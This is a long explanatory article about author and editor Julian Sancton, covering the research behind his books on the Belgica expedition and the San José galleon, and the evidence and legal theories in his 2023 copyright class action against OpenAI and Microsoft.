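# Julian Sancton: his journalism, Madhouse at the End of the Earth, and his copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft

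## Sancton's career as a magazine writer and editor

Julian Sancton is an American magazine editor who has written two narrative nonfiction books. *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* (2021) is about a Belgian expedition that spent a winter stuck in the Antarctic ice, and *Neptune's Fortune* (2026) is about a Spanish treasure ship and the man who found it. He has spent the rest of his career writing and editing long magazine articles.

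Sancton became a plaintiff in AI litigation because of his first book, and the case had little to do with his magazine work. On 21 November 2023 he sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its main financial backer at the time, accusing them of copying nonfiction books to build OpenAI's GPT language models. He was the first named plaintiff in a proposed class action, meaning that he sued in his own name and asked to represent a larger group with the same claim, which a judge had not yet approved as a class. The suit concerned training data, the text that developers copy and then adjust a language model to predict. Whether such copying is lawful depends largely on fair use, a US copyright defence that allows some copying without permission and that judges assess on four factors in the statute.

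### From Harvard to *Departures*

Most public information about Sancton's career comes from the short biographies that publishers, agents and festivals print. These differ on where he works because they date from different years.

Sancton studied history at Harvard. A note on the reading app Margins, *Julian Sancton*, specifies European history, while the retailer Audiobooks.com's page of the same title lists only history. Neither gives a graduation year.

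Sancton worked for *Vanity Fair*, *Esquire* and *Bloomberg Businessweek* before *Departures*, a luxury travel and lifestyle magazine for American Express's premium cardholders. This history comes from an old biography from the literary agency Aevitas Creative, which lists *Departures* as his current post. The biography is undated, and "worked for" could mean staff jobs, freelance assignments or both.

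Sancton was senior features editor at *Departures* for nearly a decade, according to *Why History's Harrowing Polar Expeditions Get Julian Sancton's Blood Pumping*, a short interview The Slowdown published the week *Madhouse* came out in May 2021. The interview described the magazine as recently folded, so he must have started around 2011 or 2012. He also wrote for the magazine about culture and travel, according to a contributor's note from that period at The Daily Beast. His work appeared in other publications too, including *The New Yorker*, *Wired*, *GQ* and *Playboy*.

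After *Departures* closed, BookBrowse's *Julian Sancton*, in its version of 4 May 2021, carried a publisher's biography that calls him "a writer and editor" and lists *Departures* only among the magazines that had run his work. Some retailers' pages still place him at the magazine, which closed more than five years ago.

### *The Hollywood Reporter*

His next post was at *The Hollywood Reporter*, a film and television trade magazine, where he became a senior features editor. His biographies don't say when he started. He had no stated employer in May 2021, but he had the job by 27 January 2026, when his publisher's biography was next updated for BookBrowse's later *Julian Sancton*. The New Orleans Book Festival's undated *Julian Sancton* gives his *Hollywood Reporter* title but otherwise reuses the wording that went out with *Madhouse* and mentions no second book. He probably joined before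 2026, while *Madhouse* was still his only book.

Sancton probably still holds this job. Nantucket Book Festival's *Julian Sancton* lists it, and was written later in 2026, since it refers to *Neptune's Fortune* as having come out in January. Penguin Random House's undated author page, *Julian Sancton*, also lists the job. There is no sign that he has left, but there is also no dated confirmation from the last months of 2026.

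Features are a magazine's long articles (profiles, investigations, narratives), as distinct from its news items and reviews. A features editor finds ideas or chooses among those writers propose, assigns the articles, and discusses the reporting with the writers. The editor then works on the drafts, deciding how to order the material and what to cut, and checking that the evidence supports the claims. "Senior" indicates rank, and the exact duties vary between magazines. *Ethan Smith Joins Ankler Media as News & Features Editor*, a hiring announcement from the rival Hollywood outlet The Ankler, described a job that combined developing long reported articles with overseeing several newsletters. Sancton's duties may differ.

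Editors rarely get bylines for the pieces they edit, so readers can't identify most of Sancton's work at *Departures* and *The Hollywood Reporter* and can judge him only on what he wrote himself.

### The *San José* as a magazine article

In 2015 Sancton read news reports about the *San José*, a Spanish galleon that sank in 1708 off Cartagena, in what is now Colombia. In *Stories of the Sea*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he recalled that headlines valued its gold and silver at $17 billion, which he took for a typo. Six years later, with *Madhouse* just published, he looked up what had happened since and found secrecy and conspiracy theories. He worried about repeating himself with a second sea story, so he tried the subject as an article for *Vanity Fair* before committing several years to a book.

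The ship was the flagship of the fleet that carried treasure from Spain's American colonies to Europe, where Philip V needed the money to fight the War of the Spanish Succession. An English squadron under Commodore Charles Wager caught it on 8 June 1708. After more than an hour of cannon fire at close range, it sank within minutes. Almost 600 men died, and fewer than a dozen survived. No manifest has turned up, and some of the cargo was contraband, so every figure for the treasure is a guess. Sancton's article puts it at 7 million to 12 million pesos, which many people believe to be worth more than $10 billion today. The Art Newspaper (2026), in its review of the later book, reports estimates from $4 billion to $20 billion.

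Sancton's *What Lies Beneath* (2022) ran in *Vanity Fair*'s February issue. It opens with a scene of the battle, then jumps three centuries to December 2015, when Colombia's president, Juan Manuel Santos, announced on Twitter that the galleon had been found. Santos would not disclose the location or name the discoverer, whom he described only as a white-bearded man who looked like Hemingway. Sancton also withholds the name at first, and uses the suspense to carry the reader through a fairly dense history of who claims the wreck and why.

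His treatment of the American claim best shows his method. In 1979 two New York-area stockbrokers founded a company, Glocca Morra, to look for the ship. In December 1981 its crew, working from a civilian submarine, picked up a large shiplike object on sonar, and early the next year the company reported coordinates to the Colombian government. The lead investor, Warren Stearns, expected half the treasure. When Colombia offered a quarter, Stearns refused and told officials the coordinates contained an error.

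Sancton's source for the remark is the submarine's captain, John Swann, who was in the room. Stearns died in 2010 and could not explain himself, so Sancton says only that "perhaps" he hoped to strengthen his negotiating position. The remark became important because in 2007 Colombia's Supreme Court awarded Glocca Morra's successor, Sea Search Armada, half of whatever lay at or around the reported coordinates. The government argues that the ruling is irrelevant because, by the company's own admission, the coordinates were wrong. Sancton interviewed Sea Search Armada's chief executive, then 89, and quotes the head of Colombia's legal defence agency for the opposing side.

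The depths also weaken the American claim. Glocca Morra's target lay about 200 metres down. The wreck lies at nearly 2,000 feet, or roughly 600 metres, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Discovered the 'Holy Grail' of Shipwrecks a Decade Ago*. The difference doesn't settle what "around" means in a court order, but it makes it harder to believe that the 1981 crew had found this wreck.

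The white-bearded man was Roger Dooley, a Cuban American archaeologist, whom Sancton visited at his apartment in Florida. Dooley, then 76, insisted that he was no treasure hunter and had never touched a gold coin. Sancton notes that the room held shelves of books on treasure hunting and a miniature treasure chest. He adds that the denial could be a technicality, since most colonial coins were silver, but says he doesn't think it is one. Dooley said he would refuse any share of the treasure, then wondered aloud what he would do if his backers gave him a bonus.

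### *Neptune's Fortune*

The article convinced Sancton that he had covered the story only superficially, and that Dooley's forty-year obsession was its emotional centre. The book took until January 2026, and he filed the suit against OpenAI and Microsoft roughly midway between the two.

He says he worked on it as both a journalist and a historian. For the modern half, he interviewed heads of state and ocean robotics specialists. For the colonial half, he went to the General Archive of the Indies in Seville and read many of the same 300-year-old documents that had guided Dooley. He had only high-school Spanish, and the papers were full of frantic handwriting, odd contractions and run-on sentences. Once he could decipher them, he found enough detail to reconstruct the battle. He also took a scuba course in a swimming pool in Yonkers to get a sense of how shipwreck hunters think.

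Dooley's search, which Smithsonian magazine recounts with material from the book, began by accident. In July 1984 he was searching the Seville archive for a different galleon, the *Nuestra Señora de las Mercedes*, on behalf of a Cuban state company. In a ledger he came across letters that Spaniards had smuggled out of Cartagena in 1708 to report the loss of the *San José*. In 2000, at the Library of Congress in Washington, he found a 1729 chart of the coast near Cartagena with four small x's and a label, "Shoals of the Admiral", that he took to refer to Wager. In 2013 Anthony Clake, an English hedge fund executive, agreed to pay for a search, and Santos approved it the following year.

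In 2015 the team surveyed the seabed twice with an underwater robot from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts. On the second survey the robot detected a scatter of specks, and its photographs showed bronze cannons. Dooley had learned from archives that the founder who cast the *San José*'s guns put a dolphin-shaped loop at the back of each one, while his son, who later took over the trade, used a plain knob. All the guns in the photographs had dolphins, which was the basis for identifying the wreck as the *San José*.

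The photographs also offer evidence of how the ship was lost. Spanish contemporaries said the recoil of the ship's own guns shook its leaky hull apart, while the English reported an explosion. Researchers stitched thousands of images into one picture of the site, which showed that the whole bow was missing, with a clean break near the mainmast, where the gunpowder was stored. This damage fits the English account much better.

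Dooley had planned to excavate the ship at a cost of about $70 million, but Santos suspended the process in 2018. In 2020 the next government declared everything on board to be of cultural interest, so nobody could sell it or take it out of the country. Spain claims that the ship, as a sunken warship, is still its property. Indigenous communities in Bolivia, whose ancestors mined the silver, also have a claim. In November 2025 Colombian archaeologists raised a cannon, three coins and a porcelain cup.

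Sancton told the magazine that leaving the wreck where it is benefits nobody, that the delay owed much to "pettiness and misplaced priorities", and that the wreck should belong to all of humanity. He agrees with his main character, at least on whether to excavate.

Sancton's closeness to Dooley is worth keeping in mind when reading the book. *The Accidental Discovery of the Most Valuable Shipwreck in History*, a passage on Literary Hub about the 1984 visit to Seville, follows Dooley through the streets before the archive opens and mentions the battered Rolex he never took off. Such details presumably rest on what Dooley remembered some four decades later, since they are unlikely to come from an archive. The letters and the chart are firmer evidence because other people can read them.

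Reviewers mostly liked the book. Crown published it on 27 January 2026, the date in Kirkus Reviews' *Neptune's Fortune*. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer called it "splendid", in an extract that a newsletter for collectors of books about coins reprinted as The E-Sylum's *Book Review* (2026). The Art Newspaper thought that Sancton handled the tangle of claims deftly, and Publishers Weekly's *Neptune's Fortune* found the story thrilling. The publisher's sales page, from Penguin Random House, marks it as a best seller without specifying a list. (The 2026 biographies attach the words "New York Times bestselling" only to *Madhouse*.)

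Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly both describe Dooley's profession as "self-described," and even the publisher's description says he had few serious credentials. Sancton had faced the same doubt when writing about the Florida apartment in his 2022 article, and he dealt with it by reporting what Dooley said and what was on the shelves.

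## How Madhouse at the End of the Earth was researched and written

Sancton based *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* mainly on what the men who sailed on the *Belgica* had written, because all of them were long dead by the time he heard of the ship.

### The Belgian Antarctic Expedition, 1897–1899

Adrien de Gerlache, a Belgian naval lieutenant from an old aristocratic family, planned a scientific expedition to Antarctica to chart unknown coasts, collect specimens and reach the South Magnetic Pole, where the earth's magnetic field points straight up. The pole lay on the far side of Antarctica from South America. He took more than three years to raise the money and find a crew. About 2,500 Belgians contributed money, according to *The second-worst journey in the world* (2021), The Spectator Australia's review of Sancton's book. Belgium had few experienced sailors, so de Gerlache also recruited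 Norwegians, and he hired scientists from Romania and Poland. His first mate was Roald Amundsen, a Norwegian in his mid-twenties who wanted to be a polar explorer. The *Belgica*, a 113-foot steam whaler, left Antwerp on 16 August 1897 and picked up its doctor, the American Frederick Cook, in Rio de Janeiro.

The voyage south went slowly. Some sailors nearly mutinied in Punta Arenas, Chile, the ship ran aground in the Beagle Channel, and a young sailor named Carl Wiencke went overboard and drowned. The expedition then spent about three weeks exploring what is now the Gerlache Strait. By late February 1898 the southern summer was ending and the magnetic pole was out of reach. Nobody had ever spent a winter in the Antarctic, and de Gerlache had assured his men that he would not try to winter in the ice. He steered into the pack ice of the Bellingshausen Sea anyway, and by early March the ship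 could not move.

The sun went down in May and stayed down for about seventy days. Emile Danco, who ran the magnetic measurements, died of heart failure in June. Others became listless, and then scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, spread through the ship. The New York Review of Books describes two of the breakdowns in its review. Adam Tollefsen, a sailor, believed that his shipmates were plotting to murder him, and another sailor, Jan Van Mirlo, lost his hearing and his voice overnight. Cook had learned in the Arctic that the Inuit stayed healthy on fresh meat, and he talked the crew into eating penguin, which cured most of them. He also made sick men stand naked in front of a fire to make up for the missing sunlight. De Gerlache was too ill to lead for much of this time, and Cook and Amundsen largely took over. Amundsen regarded suffering as good training and seems to have enjoyed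 the experience.

The ship was still stuck when summer returned. De Gerlache had brought half a ton of explosives to break the ice, but most had spoiled, so the men sawed a channel by hand. The ice then shifted and closed it. In mid-February 1899 the ice loosened enough for the *Belgica* to start down the channel, and a month later it reached open sea. The expedition got back to Antwerp that November with the first full year of weather records from south of the Antarctic Circle. Amundsen later led the first party to reach the South Pole. Cook claimed to have reached the North Pole, was discredited, and eventually went to prison for an oil-stock fraud.

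### Finding the story

Sancton first read about the *Belgica* in the spring of 2015, while procrastinating at his desk at *Departures*. He was reading a *New Yorker* article by Tom Kizzia about six volunteers living under a dome on a Hawaiian volcano, in a NASA-funded study of how teams might cope with a mission to Mars. Kizzia opened with the Belgian expedition and mentioned the "mad-house promenade", the men's exercise walk around the trapped ship. In the book's closing note, which Literary Hub reprinted, Sancton recalls that he noticed the phrase immediately but was more interested in Cook, a notorious huckster who had saved an expedition. He then found out that Cook had spent his last days in Larchmont, New York, in a house Sancton passed whenever he walked his dog.

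Sancton had long wanted to write a book but, he said in *Into the Dark Antarctic Night*, a UK Antarctic Heritage Trust podcast episode, had struggled to find a subject to which he could still contribute something. Few English-speaking readers had heard of the *Belgica* expedition, though Cook and de Gerlache had each published a narrative of the voyage and a Dutch-language history had come out in 1993. The reviewer who called *Madhouse* the first book-length treatment was therefore mistaken.

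Sancton thinks this was partly because the records were in so many languages. He also pointed out that British schoolchildren grew up on Scott and Shackleton, whose stories are easy to summarise. The *Belgica* had flawed leaders, and surviving a winter didn't make headlines the way a race to the pole did.

### The diaries and logs

The ship entered the Antarctic with nineteen people aboard, and at least ten men kept detailed diaries or logs, though someone later burned one of these records. Sancton therefore often had several accounts of the same week. French is his mother tongue, so he could read much of the material himself, but he needed translations of the German, Polish, Norwegian and Flemish records, which he says took a lot of time.

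Sancton had what he calls his first major breakthrough in the autumn of 2018, more than three years after he read the article. Henri de Gerlache, a filmmaker and the commander's great-grandson, invited him to the family's estate outside Ghent and showed him Adrien de Gerlache's log of the expedition, in four large hardbound volumes. On its sales page for the paperback, *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* (2022), Penguin Random House advertises this as "exclusive access to the ship's logbook". Sancton doesn't claim exclusive access in his note, which describes the visit and mentions one of the expedition's sledges under the staircase.

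The next morning he went to the Royal Belgian Institute of Natural Sciences in Brussels, which holds much of the expedition's archive. A curator, Olivier Pauwels, showed him seal bones, fish in jars and a barely visible larva of *Belgica antarctica*, a flightless midge discovered by the expedition's naturalist, Emile Racovitza. Pauwels also pulled out a drawer containing an emperor penguin the crew had killed. Its eyes were gone and its feathers had dulled, but Sancton felt this was the closest he would get to meeting a member of the expedition.

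Mystic Seaport Museum's notes on polar reading describe Amundsen's diaries, published in English in 1999, as largely monotonous weather reports with occasional moments of danger. Sancton also paid attention to what Amundsen left out. The other men complained about the food and missed the company of women, but Sancton found no mention in the diaries of Amundsen missing it, and concluded that he didn't seem to care.

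Cook, the book's hero, is also one of its main witnesses, and not an obviously reliable one. He wrote vividly, and reviewers quote him more than anyone else on board, but he was a showman who already had a reputation for exaggerating, and he later lied about the North Pole. The other diaries help in judging him. Amundsen had no need to flatter Cook in a private journal, and his entries clearly show their friendship. Cook could also be frank about the expedition's failings. In his own narrative, which is available from Project Gutenberg, he admits that a shortage of money had left the ship's polar equipment "somewhat imperfect" and that it would have been inadequate for a longer stay.

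Sancton consulted Jack Stuster, a behavioural scientist who has advised NASA and uses the *Belgica* as a case study, about the expedition's legacy. Stuster told him that he thinks of Cook when writing about the role of a ship's physician on a voyage to Mars. The book's closing note calls Cook's fire treatment the first known use of light therapy. Sancton was more cautious on the podcast, where he said that the men believed the treatment worked, but that this could have been a placebo effect, and that a fire would not have given off the ultraviolet light he associates with modern light therapy.

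### A cruise to the Gerlache Strait

In December 2018 Sancton took a weeklong cruise to Antarctica. An editor friend asked why he didn't just rely on the diaries, since the book wasn't a travelogue, and suspected him of trying to pass off a dream holiday as a business expense. Sancton concedes the friend was partly right. He flew from Punta Arenas to King George Island, skipping the rough sea crossing, and boarded a ship with room for seventy passengers.

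The landscape looked familiar to Sancton because he had studied Cook's photographs, but they couldn't convey the blue of the ice or the smell of a penguin colony. He said in *The madhouse of the first polar winter*, an interview on the website of the travel company Swoop Antarctica, that the smell surprised him more than anything else. He described it in the book as a "rotten-seafood reek". He visited at the start of summer and did not go to the Bellingshausen Sea, where the ice had trapped the ship. For the winter, which takes up most of the second half of the book, he could rely only on the written record and his imagination.

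Sancton calls the project a "five-year obsession", and six years passed between the *New Yorker* article and the book's publication. He kept his magazine job for most of that time. His closing note doesn't give a total cost, but expenses included research trips to Norway and Belgium, translations from four languages, and a cruise ticket on which he says he "splurged".

### One episode, from the record to the page

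The first chapter begins on the morning the *Belgica* left Antwerp. The passage, which Iowa City Public Library includes in its catalogue, contains enough quotation for readers to roughly distinguish the historical record from Sancton's own writing.

The details of the ship's departure came from the historical record. More than twenty thousand people lined the river under a cloudless sky, cannons fired from both banks, and a military band played the national anthem on a pontoon. The ship was so overloaded that its deck floated a foot and a half above the water. Sancton also quotes people from the time. De Gerlache wrote that his state of mind "was that of a man who has just reached his goal". His father called the crew his "dear children", and an observer, whom Sancton doesn't name, saw "a violent emotion" seize de Gerlache's face as his family's yacht turned for home. Sancton presumably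 took much of this from de Gerlache's writings and from newspapers, since reporters were following the ship in yachts.

Sancton himself chose to start there. He describes de Gerlache's birth and childhood only after the yacht taking the family home has disappeared around a bend in the river, so readers first meet de Gerlache at his happiest, before things go wrong. A prologue precedes this scene. It is set in a Kansas prison in 1926, where Amundsen, a famous Norwegian, visits Cook, an elderly doctor held as inmate 23118. In the Dutch edition, *Waanzin aan het einde van de aarde* (2021), the prologue ends without naming either man. Sancton withheld Dooley's name in a similar way a year later in *Vanity Fair*.

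Sancton mostly tells the Antwerp scene in the order the day unfolded, but he pauses at length over a stop a few miles downriver, where the crew loaded half a ton of tonite, an explosive, while the party continued on deck. He describes how ice could destroy the ship and explains that de Gerlache expected the tonite to be more than enough, adding that this was the first time de Gerlache underestimated Antarctica. No diarist could have written that last remark on the day, but Sancton knew that the explosives would fail, and he wanted his readers to remember them when they did.

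Sancton also describes the expedition in the language of debt. He treats de Gerlache's line about having reached his goal as a mistake about money, because the commander had forgotten that his "glory was on credit". The tonite is an "insurance policy", and the family is "wagering their good name". In later passages, which The Spectator Australia quotes, the public has made a "national emotional investment" in the voyage and the expedition suffers from a "glory deficit". This language, which appears to be Sancton's own, suits de Gerlache, who had spent three years asking people for money. It also gives the separate facts a common explanation, that he took foolish risks because he felt he owed people a triumph.

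The "glory deficit" is part of the book's most serious accusation, that de Gerlache got the ship stuck on purpose. His diary entry for 5 March 1898 records only that he had unfurled all the sails and the ship wasn't moving. Sancton argues largely from what de Gerlache did. A storm gave him a reason to shelter in the pack, but he went much further in than shelter required, at a time of year when he knew the ship would get stuck. Being trapped would cost no extra money, nobody could desert, and the story would be dramatic. The argument is persuasive, and it fits the guilt that, according to The New York Review of Books, tormented de Gerlache afterwards. It is still a judgement about a dead man's motives, and another historian could interpret the same log more kindly.

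Elsewhere Sancton's guesses are smaller, and he sometimes marks them. He writes that de Gerlache's mother sobbed "as if" she had a premonition of never seeing her son again. He does not mark the guess that de Gerlache "burned with excitement" behind a calm face, but the commander's own remark about reaching his goal makes it a fairly safe one.

### Publication and reviews

Crown, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* on 4 May 2021, according to the publisher's list of editions. W.H. Allen published it in Britain, and the Dutch translation appeared the same year. Penguin Random House calls the book a *New York Times* bestseller on the paperback's page but doesn't give the week or rank. *The Times*, *The Sunday Times* and the *New Statesman* all listed it among their books of the year, according to Penguin's British sales page.

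The reviews were very good. In a *New York Times Book Review* piece excerpted on the review aggregator Book Marks, Nicole Cliffe called the book "exquisitely researched" and praised Sancton's use of the diaries to bring out the men's fears and rivalries. *The New York Review of Books* called it "a vivid horror story" and admired the chapters on the winter, when the cat died and the men lay awake listening to the rats. *The Spectator Australia* found it "superbly told".

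Those last two reviews are of little use for checking the book's history. The first says the ship was stuck in the ice for eighteen months, but it was about a year. The second says the expedition's magnetic specialist was washed overboard, but he died of heart failure, and it was Wiencke who drowned. Both reviewers were judging the storytelling and seem to have taken the research on trust.

The most useful criticism came from Sara Wheeler, a travel writer who has written her own book about Antarctica. She reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Penguin Australia's *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* (2022), and Book Marks' *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* has a longer extract from her review. She thought Sancton handled the material adroitly, corrected faulty observations and scrupulously avoided speculation. But she said his prose "tends toward the purple" and doubted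 that the book matched the two best Antarctic memoirs, by Apsley Cherry-Garrard and Frank Worsley, who were both on the expeditions they described. Publishers Weekly's *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* is otherwise warm but also says the writing sometimes becomes melodramatic. The Antwerp chapter supports these complaints to some extent. In it, de Gerlache looks back at a "roiling sea of banners and hats and handkerchiefs" while the entire town seems to vibrate.

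## The complaint of November 2023 and its evidence

Novelists sued OpenAI before Sancton did. On 19 September 2023, the Authors Guild, a professional body for American writers, and seventeen fiction writers, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, brought a proposed class action in federal court in Manhattan. The *Class Action Complaint* (Geman, Stoler, Bensberg and colleagues, 2023) proposed a class of fiction writers only, which excluded writers of history and biography, and did not name Microsoft as a defendant.

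The trial law firm Susman Godfrey filed a suit for nonfiction authors in the same court on 21 November, with Sancton as the plaintiff. In its announcement, *Lawsuit Seeks to Hold OpenAI and Microsoft Liable for “Rampant Theft”*, the firm called this the first copyright class action against OpenAI to name Microsoft as well. Other authors had already sued Microsoft over AI, though not together with OpenAI. The former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee and several religious writers had sued Microsoft, Meta and others that October over a dataset that contained their books, according to The Hill's *Pulitzer Prize winners join AI copyright lawsuit*.

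No known account explains how Sancton and the firm met. Sancton may have approached the firm, or the firm may have looked for a nonfiction author. Sancton's lead lawyer, Justin Nelson, has discussed how he got into AI cases, but not Sancton. He told Shrake (2025), in *Asked & Answered with Susman Godfrey's Justin Nelson*, that he took up such cases partly because he found large language models "very scary". He also told Todd (2025), in *Litigators of the Week*, that a mid-2024 news story about the AI company Anthropic's use of pirated books led to a later suit against that company, and that a number of authors had contacted his side because of the OpenAI litigation.

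No public statement by Sancton about the suit, or about AI in general, has turned up. His law firm's announcement quotes only Nelson. The Cyprus Mail reported that Sancton "said" OpenAI had copied tens of thousands of nonfiction books, but that accusation comes from the complaint. Sancton agreed to the suit, but phrases such as "rampant theft" are his lawyers' words. By contrast, the veteran journalists Nicholas Basbanes and Nicholas Gage, who brought their own suit in early 2024, talked to the press about it. Fortune (2024) reported that Basbanes had tried chatbots and found them impressive but prone to falsehoods.

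In its coverage of the suit, the Cyprus Mail described Sancton as a *Hollywood Reporter* editor, so he had joined the magazine by November 2023, more than two years before his publisher's biography mentioned it.

### The two claims

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Nelson, Salinas, Nath and colleagues, 2023), which Sancton's lawyers filed on 19 December, is the fullest statement of the case. It makes two claims, direct and contributory infringement.

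The direct claim rests on a copyright owner's exclusive right to reproduce a work. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's software breaks a book's text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts them into numbers. The model gets an incomplete passage and predicts what comes next. The software compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the model to make the same mistake less likely, and repeats this millions or billions of times. This requires a copy of the text on OpenAI's computers, and the lawyers allege that OpenAI and Microsoft made hundreds of copies of the authors' works.

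OpenAI had more or less conceded the general point in 2019, in comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office that the Guild's complaint quotes. The company wrote that analysing large bodies of data "necessarily involves first making copies of the data to be analyzed". The parties still disputed whether OpenAI had copied any particular book, and whether the copying was fair use.

Sancton's lawyers tried to answer the fair use defence in advance. AI companies argue that a model learns from books much as a person does. The lawyers replied that people who learn from books buy them, or borrow them from libraries that bought them, so authors earn something. They also argued that OpenAI was building a machine to produce the kind of writing authors sell, and that the company had deprived authors of licence fees. They cited OpenAI's deal with the Associated Press as evidence of a market for licences.

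Not every nonfiction author agreed that authors had lost much in licence fees. Albergotti (2023) broke the news of the suit for Semafor in *OpenAI, Microsoft sued for copyright infringement in class-action lawsuit*, and added that his own book was almost certainly in the training data. He didn't much mind, and guessed that the use might be worth a few cents to him, but he thought AI companies should at least have to buy a copy. A company that should have bought a copy of *Madhouse* would owe Sancton only his share of one sale, but if it also needed a licence to train on the book, it would owe him whatever that licence would have cost.

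Microsoft faces both claims. The lawyers accuse it of direct infringement because copies of the books sat on computers that it built and ran. The contributory claim applies to a party that knows about someone else's infringement and materially helps with it. (The lawyers also bring it against the holding companies that control OpenAI's operating business.)

The lawyers had plenty of evidence that Microsoft had helped OpenAI. Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in the company, and in 2020 it announced a supercomputer built exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips. The lawyers got more evidence after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, four days before Sancton sued. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spent that week reassuring customers, and said of OpenAI in an interview, "We are below them, above them, around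 them." The lawyers quoted the interview in the amended complaint.

Sancton's lawyers had much less evidence of what Microsoft knew. They argued that it must have learned about the copyrighted books while vetting its investment or while its engineers worked with OpenAI's, and that it "would have known" that OpenAI took its training data indiscriminately from the internet. They quoted no Microsoft document about books. Their closest evidence was a filing by another OpenAI investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which acknowledged that much of the material needed to train such models would be under copyright. Albergotti pointed out that Microsoft had not chosen the training data or designed the models.

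The day before Sancton sued, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a suit against Meta by the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors, calling it "nonsensical" to treat a language model as an adaptation of their books. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI sued over alleged unauthorized use of nonfiction authors' work* (2023) was too pessimistic about Sancton's case when it concluded that authors would probably have to show that a model could reproduce their work, and that copying for training would not be enough. The judge had rejected arguments about the model itself and its output, whereas Sancton's direct claim concerns the copies that OpenAI made before the model could produce anything.

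The Cyprus Mail reported that OpenAI declined to comment on Sancton's suit, citing pending litigation, and that Microsoft did not immediately respond. It also reported that the companies had denied the allegations in the various authors' suits.

### What belongs to Sancton and what doesn't

Copyright protects how an author expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. People and chatbots may repeat that penguin meat cured most of the *Belgica* crew's scurvy, even if Sancton spent months in archives confirming it. Sancton also does not own the words he quotes from de Gerlache, Cook and Amundsen.

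Sancton owns his sentences, such as the ones that present the expedition's explosives as an insurance policy. He also owns his original choices in selecting and arranging the facts, such as opening in the Kansas prison and holding back de Gerlache's childhood until the ship has sailed. Another writer could tell the same story in a different order and different words. His argument that de Gerlache trapped the ship on purpose is harder to protect, because courts have generally treated a historian's theory about what happened as free for others to use.

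The lawyers mostly keep to this distinction in the amended complaint. They say OpenAI exploited the choice and order of words, syntax, story structure, and the "arrangement and organization of facts". They also list "themes", which is doubtful, since nobody owns a theme such as ambition leading to disaster. Copyright doesn't protect style either, and the lawyers seem to have noticed this. In the original complaint, as quoted in ClassAction.org's *OpenAI, Microsoft Used Copyrighted Nonfiction Works to Train ChatGPT, Class Action Claims*, they accused the models of mimicking the "syntax, style, and themes" of books. A month later they had changed "style" to "voice", though this may not help much.

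The distinction between facts and their expression does little to help OpenAI on the question of copying, because copying a whole book means copying its sentences as well as its facts. It could matter more for fair use, because one of the four factors is the nature of the copied work, and courts tend to protect factual works less than fiction. Sancton therefore has a slightly weaker argument on that factor than the novelists in the Guild's case.

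His lawyers also emphasised the work behind the book. According to Albergotti, the original complaint said Sancton spent five years and tens of thousands of dollars on *Madhouse*. Effort and expense don't create a copyright, so they are relevant mainly to the argument about harm, which is that fewer people will write such books if companies can use them for free.

### Did OpenAI train on *Madhouse*?

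OpenAI has not published a list of the books it used, so the lawyers had no document that named *Madhouse*. They relied on an answer from ChatGPT and on an argument about pirated books.

According to the complaint, someone asked ChatGPT about *Madhouse* soon after the chatbot's release in November 2022, and it replied "Yes", the book "is included in my training data". The complaint doesn't include the exact question, the date or the model version.

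ChatGPT's answer is weak evidence that it was trained on *Madhouse*. A language model has no list of its training texts. It produces a likely continuation of the conversation, as the lawyers' own account of training implies, and "yes" is a likely reply when the question is whether it has read a well-known book. The lawyers don't report testing the answer, which they could easily have done by asking the same question about an invented title or a book that came out after the training ended. If ChatGPT had claimed to have read those too, its answer about *Madhouse* would be worthless as evidence.

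The Guild's lawyers had also cited a ChatGPT response from January 2023, according to which it was "possible" that some of the model's training books were under copyright, and likely that some were unauthorised. They presented this as an admission, although a model could generate such a response from public discussion of AI.

Sancton's lawyers allege that OpenAI later "re-calibrated" ChatGPT to stop it from revealing what it was trained on. That may be true, but OpenAI would have had good reason to stop ChatGPT from making statements about its training data even if they were guesses.

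The lawyers had slightly more evidence for each of the other authors who joined the case in December. They wrote that ChatGPT had produced detailed, accurate summaries of those authors' books. They argued that it could do so only because OpenAI had trained it on the books, but the claim that this was the only possible reason is hard to defend. When Silverman sued OpenAI in July 2023, Fortune (2023) raised the possibility that ChatGPT could summarise her memoir because it had absorbed customer reviews and online chatter about it. The Guild's lawyers answered this objection better by arguing that the summaries usually contained details that reviews didn't. Sancton's lawyers mention no summary of *Madhouse*.

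The complaint also cites a University of California, Berkeley, study that found GPT-4 had memorised passages from hundreds of copyrighted books. The study covered popular fiction, so it does not show whether GPT-4 memorised Sancton's nonfiction book about the Antarctic.

The argument about pirated books starts from OpenAI's description of GPT-3, which it trained partly on Books1 and Books2, two collections of books from the internet that together made up about 15 percent of the training set. OpenAI has not disclosed what was in Books2, but its size led outsiders to suspect that it came from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated books. In Law, disrupted's *Inside the Largest Copyright Recovery in History*, Rohit Nath, one of Sancton's lawyers, later described LibGen, the best known of these libraries, as a Russian site that has survived several attempts to shut it down.

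The lawyers then cite a different dataset, Books3. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, built it from pirated books on a site called Bibliotik to give other people training data as good as OpenAI's. Unlike Books2, it was public, and anyone could look up a title. The lawyers don't claim that OpenAI used Books3. They reason that a book in Books3 was probably also in Books2, because the two collections were about the same size and probably came from similar sources.

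The amended complaint is inconsistent about whether *Madhouse* was in Books3. Paragraph 92 lists Sancton among twelve authors whose works are in the dataset. Each author is then discussed in a separate paragraph. Eleven of these paragraphs state that particular books are in Books3, but paragraph 99, on Sancton, refers only to pirated copies of *Madhouse* on sites such as LibGen.

Paragraph 99 is probably the accurate one, because Presser released Books3 in late 2020, about half a year before *Madhouse* came out. The paragraph on the journalist Jonathan Alter fits the same pattern. It lists three of his older books as part of Books3, but describes his biography of Jimmy Carter, from the autumn of 2020, only as available on pirate sites. Whoever drafted paragraph 92 most likely copied in the full list of plaintiffs without checking each one.

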